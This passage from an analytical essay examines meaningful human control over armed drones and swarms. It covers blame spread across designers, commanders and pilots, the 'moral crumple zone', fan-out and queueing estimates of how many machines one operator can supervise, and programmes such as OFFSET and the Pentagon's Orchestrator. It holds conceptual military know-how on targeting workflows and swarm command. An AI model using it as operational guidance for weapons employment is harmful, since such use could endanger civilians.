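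The drone pilot may be responsible too. Van den Hoven argues that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, or have others check it. His example is an airline pilot who relies on software to avoid collisions. The drone pilot could have asked before the mission how an analyst's warning would arrive. If the pilot asked and received a reassuring but false answer, responsibility moves back to whoever gave it. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

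Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also propose a tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the morally relevant facts and to people's reasons for acting. Applying it means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. The crew fired when the man had a carpet on his shoulder, and it would also have fired if he had been carrying a launcher. Its decision did not respond to the difference, so it lacked meaningful control. This would be true even if the man had turned out to be a gunman, because the crew would have been right only by luck.

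A force can test for this before anyone dies by having instructors give analysts invented doubts during exercises and count how many reach the pilot in time. The tracing condition would also require the force to train at least one person in how the whole arrangement can fail, and to make clear that this person will have to answer for any failure.

"At least one person" is a low standard, because a single well-informed official could meet it for an entire fleet even if the crews knew very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control. They don't offer tracing as a way to decide how much blame each person deserves.

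### Was control ever in one place?

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to look for meaningful control in the person who fires. Merel Ekelhof describes a routine bombing mission in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post giving her own views, not the organisation's. An F-16 pilot must attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives the compound's coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended choice of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked the target. Once the aircraft is in range, its computer suggests when to release the bombs and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

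If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to make an informed judgement about the target, this pilot may not have it, even on an ordinary crewed mission. Ekelhof concludes that we should ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. She calls this distributed control, but uses the term more broadly than van Diggelen and colleagues do. Her meaning includes people who set objectives or approve targets long before take-off, as well as those who control the aircraft in real time.

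Lena Trabucco takes a similar position in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises her three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies*. "No single actor bears all responsibility," she writes. Designers exercise judgement when they choose the data and decide what appears on the screen. Commanders exercise it by limiting where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, and in some ways they have the least control of the three.

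*What is meaningful human control anyway*, an earlier Modern War Institute article by Trabucco, opens with an invented case. An operator has 15 seconds to decide on an attack before a vehicle reaches a residential area. With one second left and no answer from the operator, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that asking only about the operator's control overlooks the designers and the planner who allowed the drone to attack in that area. She mentions the problem of many hands and treats it partly as an opportunity, since each of those people can build some human judgement into the weapon.

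A supporter of meaningful human control says in a reply published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the concept already covered the systems, processes and doctrines around a weapon. If so, the two sides disagree more about whether the term is still useful than about where control lies.

On this view, the pilot in the carpet case bears only part of the responsibility. The designers are responsible for highlighting words about weapons but not words expressing doubt, whoever planned the mission is responsible for giving the coordinator so many conversations to follow, and the commander is responsible for the order. Trabucco wants states to specify which people exercise judgement, and where and when they do so. A force that did this would have to write down who decides what a man is carrying, and might notice that nobody was assigned to reconcile the pilot's opinion with the analyst's.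 She also wants legal advisers to take part in design from the beginning, and one of them might have questioned the list of words to highlight.

Ekelhof's example supports this view best where planners can settle most questions in advance, as with a compound, which doesn't move. But the man with the carpet appeared minutes before the attack, so only the people watching him could judge what he was carrying. Ekelhof accepts that a pilot may have a very different role when targets come up during a mission.

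Showing that many people shape an attack doesn't settle who should answer for it, and by itself only restates the problem of many hands. In the Modern War Institute article, Trabucco argues that rules about responsibility are vital but distinct from meaningful human control, because they matter after an attack and don't affect how the weapon behaves. This is compatible with the view of van Diggelen and colleagues, who call control necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. So a team could have meaningful control and still leave the question of blame open.

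### The person nearest the trigger

The political scientist Ingvild Bode is less comfortable with spreading decisions around. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that when people work with AI, agency, the ability to make choices and act on them, becomes distributed between them and the machines. The machines' share can grow without anyone intending it, for example because people under pressure tend to trust a program's output over their own judgement. Bode thinks this raises fundamental moral and legal questions, which armed forces can't answer simply by keeping a human at the end of the process.

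She also warns that such a human can become a "moral crumple zone", a term she takes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame for a process they had little influence over. In the invented case, that person would probably be the pilot. Investigators would have a recording of the pilot reporting a launcher and then firing, but no recording of anyone contradicting the report. The commander could truthfully say that the pilot had been sure. The designers, the planner and the coordinator would each have contributed a little, in ways that are hard to see on video.

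Blame doesn't always end up with one person. In the Uruzgan case, McHale criticised the command posts as well as the drone's crew, but few attacks receive such a thorough investigation.

Bode's argument mainly gives a reason not to hold the pilot responsible for the man's death by default, and she doesn't offer a rule for deciding who is responsible. She recommends that armed forces map how people and machines share decisions, judge which arrangements are acceptable, and turn the results into practical guidelines. She suggests that leaving more to machines may be less of a problem in processing data than in proposing targets. The highlighting program shows how hard it can be to separate the two, since it only sorted messages but still helped determine whether a man would die.

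Her argument applies less strongly to teams than to machines. If the coordinator had overlooked the message in a list with no highlighting, the man would still have died, but people would have made every decision during the attack. They might still dispute who was at fault, but they could all explain themselves, accept blame and face punishment. The risk of a moral crumple zone remains, because it depends on how little influence the blamed person had, and colleagues can reduce that influence just as machines can.

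Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that a lone operator would be easier to designate as responsible, but that doesn't make it fairer to blame one. Someone who had to fly the aircraft, point the camera and answer the commander might have had even less chance of recognising a carpet, with no analyst to suggest it.

A crew could make it easier to say who is responsible for an attack by deciding before the mission who must collect doubts about the target, and by giving that person the power to stop the attack. The coordinator would be an obvious choice, but would need fewer conversations to follow and a display that shows the doubts. Otherwise, the coordinator would only replace the pilot as the person blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

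## Using more automation instead of more people

Software can take over some of an overloaded operator's work without adding another person to coordinate with. So even if all six premises hold, a commander should choose a team only if it works better than using a more capable machine or simplifying the mission.

### Orders given before the mission

Besides real-time control by one person or several, van Diggelen and colleagues describe three patterns that free people from constantly attending to the machine. In prior control, people give the machine a precise plan hours or even days ahead, and it carries it out without further contact. For example, someone at a base plans a low flight over a village to take photographs and chooses a route that avoids sacred buildings. The planner makes that moral decision before take-off, so the drone only has to follow the route.

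Prior control needs no radio link or quick human reactions, and the operator has nothing to do during the flight. It does require foresight, which van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness. The third level of Endsley's model also involves prediction, but only from current events, as when an operator predicts where a moving car will be in a minute. Anticipatory awareness means imagining situations that current events don't suggest. If the drone comes across a funeral procession that the planner never thought of, the planner's foresight was faulty, and they may have lost meaningful control as a result.

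The paper's military example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a particular signature, then attacks it without human approval. Its users have to foresee only what might happen in those two hours, and its makers did not design it for cities. The time limit matters because the chance of something unforeseen that would make the attack wrong grows with time. If that chance were 1 per cent each minute, it would be about 10 per cent over ten minutes and 70 per cent over two hours. In an empty desert, the risk per minute might be a hundred times smaller, which would reduce the two-hour figure to about 1 per cent.

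If nobody can write a detailed enough plan, people can give the machine a goal and let it choose the actions. With satellite navigation, for example, the driver enters a destination and the system picks the route. The driver doesn't need to know the algorithm, but does know that roads lead to the destination and that the system obeys basic traffic rules. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this knowledge of the machine's behaviour "system understanding", and goal-based control requires both it and foresight.

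Giving a machine a goal saves the operator from planning its every action, but the operator has to predict how it would pursue that goal in all likely situations. The paper applies this test to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people whose photographs someone has uploaded. An operator would have to know whether a drone would attack a target surrounded by bystanders, and what it would do when two people look alike. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could know all this, so the weapon fails the test. They also reject the idea that the operator can simply trust the manufacturer and the agency that certified the weapon. They argue that neither made the moral decision, because both were far from the attack and knew nothing of its circumstances.

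They propose goal-based control for highly unpredictable environments, which is in tension with their view that foresight is nearly impossible there. It probably works best in moderately unpredictable environments, where the operator can't predict which road a vehicle will take but can predict what it will meet on the way. It is poorly suited to the house with the walled courtyard, because an order to attack the gunmen there leaves the machine to identify them.

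### Machines as teammates

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a job and adjust to each other, communicating when they need to and working separately when they can. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots searching a house. The robots enter the tight and dangerous spaces first. One finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, and the other uses a thermal camera to find a man hiding in a closet.

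The soldiers don't have to steer the robots or foresee everything in the house, so they have less work than under real-time control. But they must stay ready to step in, and they need what the paper calls justified trust, meaning good reason to believe that the robots will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. This trust takes time to develop, as it does in a human crew.

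In 2024 van Diggelen and colleagues judged that control through teaming was not yet feasible. They wrote that the most sophisticated AI systems were only beginning to show elementary teamwork, and that language models still fell short of human-level teaming. Machines have since become better at working with one another. In January 2026 the US military ran its first Swarm Forge experiment, in which a leader drone and three expendable drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the software company Auterion said one operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Yet the narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. The two accounts differ on whether the operator or the drone chose the targets, which matters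 more for human control than the number of drones.

Larger groups have cooperated in simulation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Learned models propose actions, a separate program checks each consequential one against fixed limits, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the final decision. People set the aims and constraints, approve consequential actions and can override the system. MSBAI gives language models no authority over consequential actions, partly because a 2024 analysis found them often unreliable as planners on their own. That analysis is old for such a fast-moving field. The company also argues that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it wasn't trained on, and this reason should stay valid for longer.

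This design requires less trust in the machine and more in the check. It should work well for keeping aircraft apart, because engineers can specify a safe distance in metres, but there is no comparable formula for telling a rolled carpet from a rocket launcher. The 2024 judgement therefore looks out of date for tasks such as coordinating movement, but tests with simulated aircraft and tanks give soldiers little reason to trust a machine to identify civilians.

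### How many machines can one person manage?

A machine that needs less attention leaves its operator free to manage others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage at once, as one way to measure how much attention a robot demands. Let *T* be the time a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and let *I* be the time the operator then needs to put it right. While one machine runs alone, the operator can attend to *T*/*I* others. Counting that machine as well,

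fan-out = *T*/*I* + 1.

If a drone can search alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten drones. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A driver can hardly ignore a car for a moment, so one person can't drive two at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can manage many.

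*I* is fixed in the formula, but Olsen and Wood expect it to grow with the number of robots. The operator has to work out which robot needs help, recall what it was doing, solve its problem and give the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If managing ten drones lengthens each interaction from one minute to a minute and a half, fan-out falls from ten to seven.

Trust also matters, because operators who doubt a machine will manage fewer of them, however capable it is. Olsen and Wood's first measurements of how long their simulated robots could run alone were much too high. Videotapes showed that people often redirected a robot before it got stuck, and gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it to solve small problems by itself.

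Machines also have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time *W* to the formula:

fan-out = *T*/(*I* + *W*) + 1.

If the drones in the example wait two minutes on average, fan-out drops from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell regard even this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person will handle well.

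They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the more demanding sessions, counting the waits lowered the estimates of fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, with the smallest drop for the most automated display.

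Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had not noticed, rather than from queues. These problems accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. One display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak. But the finding about unnoticed problems is consistent with the case of the delivery-drone pilots who overlooked bad weather while they had little to do. It also suggests that faster commands alone will not raise fan-out very far.

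### One order for the whole group

An operator can avoid the formula's limit by commanding a group instead of its individual members. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways the effort of command can vary with the size of the group. A single order to the group takes the same effort whatever its size. Separate orders to independent machines take effort in proportion to their number. If the machines depend on one another, the effort can grow faster than their number. For instance, someone steering two vehicles that push a box by its corners has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

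Suppose that every order takes 30 seconds and, in the worst case, that each pair of machines needs an adjustment of its own.

| Machines | One order to the group | One order to each machine | One adjustment for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 100 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 41 hours |

Group orders work only if software fills in the details. In the system that Taranta and colleagues built at the defence company Northrop Grumman, an operator can order an overhead scan of an area, and the software divides the area into regions and sends drones to cover them. This resembles a sports playbook, in which the leader picks a play and the players know what to do.

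The system took part in OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA on swarms in cities. In a field experiment in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is the strongest demonstration of its kind described here, but that user had a good deal of help. Over five large field experiments, the people running the swarm had settled into five roles:

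- A commander set the objectives, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on.
- The operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm and reported what it found.
- A health engineer watched the network and the individual vehicles, and fixed faults remotely.
- A field operations officer organised launches, recoveries, maintenance and safety.
- Support staff handled the vehicles on the ground.

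Taranta and colleagues report that each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without overload. They expect to need fewer support staff as the hardware improves. The division between commander, operator and engineer seems more likely to last, and these three roles form a team that divides control by level and function.

Group orders stop helping when vehicles need individual attention, as in the engineer's job. Suppose that each of the 174 vehicles gets into trouble once every 100 minutes and needs 30 seconds of attention. One person handling these 1.74 demands a minute would be busy 87 per cent of the time. By the queueing formula used earlier, a vehicle in trouble would wait more than three minutes on average, even if that person gave the swarm no orders.

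More automation doesn't reduce the time people need to judge targets either. If the drones find 20 people who might be fighters and each takes three minutes to assess, somebody has an hour's work to do, whether four drones found them or four hundred.

### Programmes built for one operator

The American military usually needs at least one trained operator for each drone, Breaking Defense reports. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, to change this. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) described it as a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions machines can execute. It should work with any make of vehicle and, according to Breaking Defense, let one servicemember without special training direct a whole group. An order might tell the vehicles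 to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line.

Such orders set goals, but the operator can change them during the mission. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow for this mixture by classifying control according to what people control, when they control it and who does so. Each category has three options, giving 27 possible patterns. Ships and aircraft that follow waypoints from a control station already combine goals with real-time control. An Orchestrator operator would therefore need to understand the system and stay aware of the current situation. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the officers behind the challenge, similarly said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

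Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November. A Navy SEAL who works on the programme said it was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". Reducing workload is still an aim for now, as the Pentagon will publish the results of the challenge when it ends.

Others are working towards the same arrangement. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* describes growing interest across the American services in controllers that handle several uncrewed systems at once. *One2Many* (Ρέκκας, 2026) covers a product line from the Israeli company Elbit Systems for centrally coordinating large numbers of air and ground vehicles. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап разработал единый пульт управления разными типами дронов в боевых условиях* (2026)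 describes a controller from the Israeli startup EyesAtop that lets one soldier fly different models of drone simultaneously. Aviation Week reports on a demonstration by the drone maker Aeronautics of one user operating several drones (*Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*) and on trials of a drone swarming system by the French company Thales (*Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*).

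| Programme | What it has shown | What its backers want |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET (United States) | One user controlled 174 vehicles, with a team around that user | Swarms of 250 vehicles in cities |
| Swarm Forge (United States) | Four drones hit three simulated tanks; Auterion says one operator chose the targets | Coordinated attacks by swarms |
| Orchestrator (United States) | Results not yet public | One person directs a mixed fleet in plain language |
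| Aeronautics (Israel) | The company says one operator controlled several drones | Wider use of the same arrangement |
| One2Many (Israel) | A product launch | Real-time coordination of many air and ground vehicles |
| SwarmMaster (Thales) | Flight trials have begun | One operator for a group of drones |

These demonstrations are good evidence that many machines can receive and carry out one person's order, but much weaker evidence that the person understands what all those machines are doing. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested that understanding more directly, though with civilian work. Six professional drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that displayed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. The researchers measured the pilots' awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

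The pilots kept their awareness with five to ten drones. With more, they began to wait for alerts and react to them. Waiting for an alert may be acceptable when a drone has a low battery, but no alert will sound for a child the software has not recognised. The study was small, and its well-mapped buildings made the task easier than it would be on a battlefield.

### The one-person Reaper

Lieutenant General Otto's 2015 proposal for a one-person Reaper crew was less ambitious. Stephen Trimble, a reporter for FlightGlobal, told PRI that Otto had in mind a control station like the cockpit of a single-seat fighter such as the F-16. Trimble said the motive was to save money. He thought a well-designed new cockpit might reduce stress but did not expect it to directly affect burn-out, which he linked to irregular hours, lost sleep and uncertain careers.

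The idea seems to have gone no further for the Reaper, since van Diggelen and colleagues still described a pilot and a sensor operator a decade after Otto spoke. The Shadow study had already made a similar case for one operator with better automation, but its estimates were never tested either. Neither example shows that one person would have failed.

D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports a later Air Force test, in early October, in which the pilot of a single-seat F-22 took control of an uncrewed YFQ-44A. One person in a cockpit directed a second aircraft, while a Reaper still needs two people on the ground. But a Reaper's sensor operator spends hours studying people on the ground, which an F-22 pilot could hardly do while flying. How much one person can manage depends on how much the second aircraft needs from them, and a short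 demonstration doesn't show how much that would be in combat.

### Which option suits which task?

The options deal with different difficulties, and most of them do little about ambiguous targets.

| Difficulty | More operators | Plans or goals set beforehand | One operator giving group orders | A narrower mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous targets | Helps if those who have doubts can stop the attack | Poor, because nobody can foresee each case | Little help, because each target still needs judging | Helps by ruling out attacks on such targets |
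| Events too fast for people | Little help | Suits targets that a machine can recognise reliably | Little help if a person must approve each action | Helps only if the force can avoid the threat |
| Lost radio link | No help once the link is gone | Suits short, predictable tasks | Works only for orders already given | Helps if the drone can safely stop or return |
| Many machines | Helps with faults and exceptions | Suits routine work | Best for moving and searching | Helps by using fewer at once |

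When targets are ambiguous, automation is most useful for tasks other than judging the target. If software flies the aircraft and monitors the engine, the operator can give the courtyard full attention. A second person can then watch the back door or question the operator's conclusion. A machine teammate might eventually do the same, once soldiers have evidence that it recognises civilians in places like this one.

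When operators have only seconds to react, more automation is better than more people. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, two operators who have to talk to each other may well react more slowly than one. People can decide beforehand to let a defensive gun fire automatically at anything small and very fast approaching over open sea, though the same rule would be reckless near an airport.

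A force can combine real-time control with a plan for losing contact. The operator of an armed drone might make every decision while the link works, with the drone under a standing instruction to hold fire and fly home if the link fails. The operator must also know whether the drone is under real-time control or following the plan. DIU therefore requires the Orchestrator to show realistically whether communications are available and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control".

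Automation and extra people work best together when there are many machines. In an m:N operation, *m* people jointly manage *N* vehicles, so the team can give group orders and still have somebody free for a vehicle that needs help. Taranta and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two people controlled 50 drones. In the example of 174 vehicles, a second person answering the same queue would cut the average wait from more than three minutes to about seven seconds, not counting time spent coordinating. That person would help the whole fleet, whereas one extra person shared among 174 separate crews would make little difference to each.

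A commander can also narrow the mission until one operator can handle it. Diplomats recognise several kinds of control, and two of them can narrow a mission in this way, namely limits on the weapon and limits on where people may use it. The Harpy's users benefit from both, because it hunts only for radars and its makers did not intend it for cities. A commander could also let a drone watch a town but forbid it to fire there, or assign it one street instead of five.

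Narrowing the area an operator watches can help nearly as much as adding a second operator. If watching fewer streets removes a third of the 1.8 demands a minute in the earlier queueing example, a lone operator's average wait falls from four and a half minutes to 45 seconds. The average wait is 38 seconds for two operators who share a queue and need some coordination. With a lone operator, it also remains easy to identify who was operating the system if something goes wrong.

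Restricting a mission can reduce the operator's workload, but it also limits what the mission can achieve. If a commander forbids firing into a courtyard, the operator no longer has to decide within seconds who is behind the wall. But the troops in the street are still under fire, and they may have to withdraw or go in themselves.
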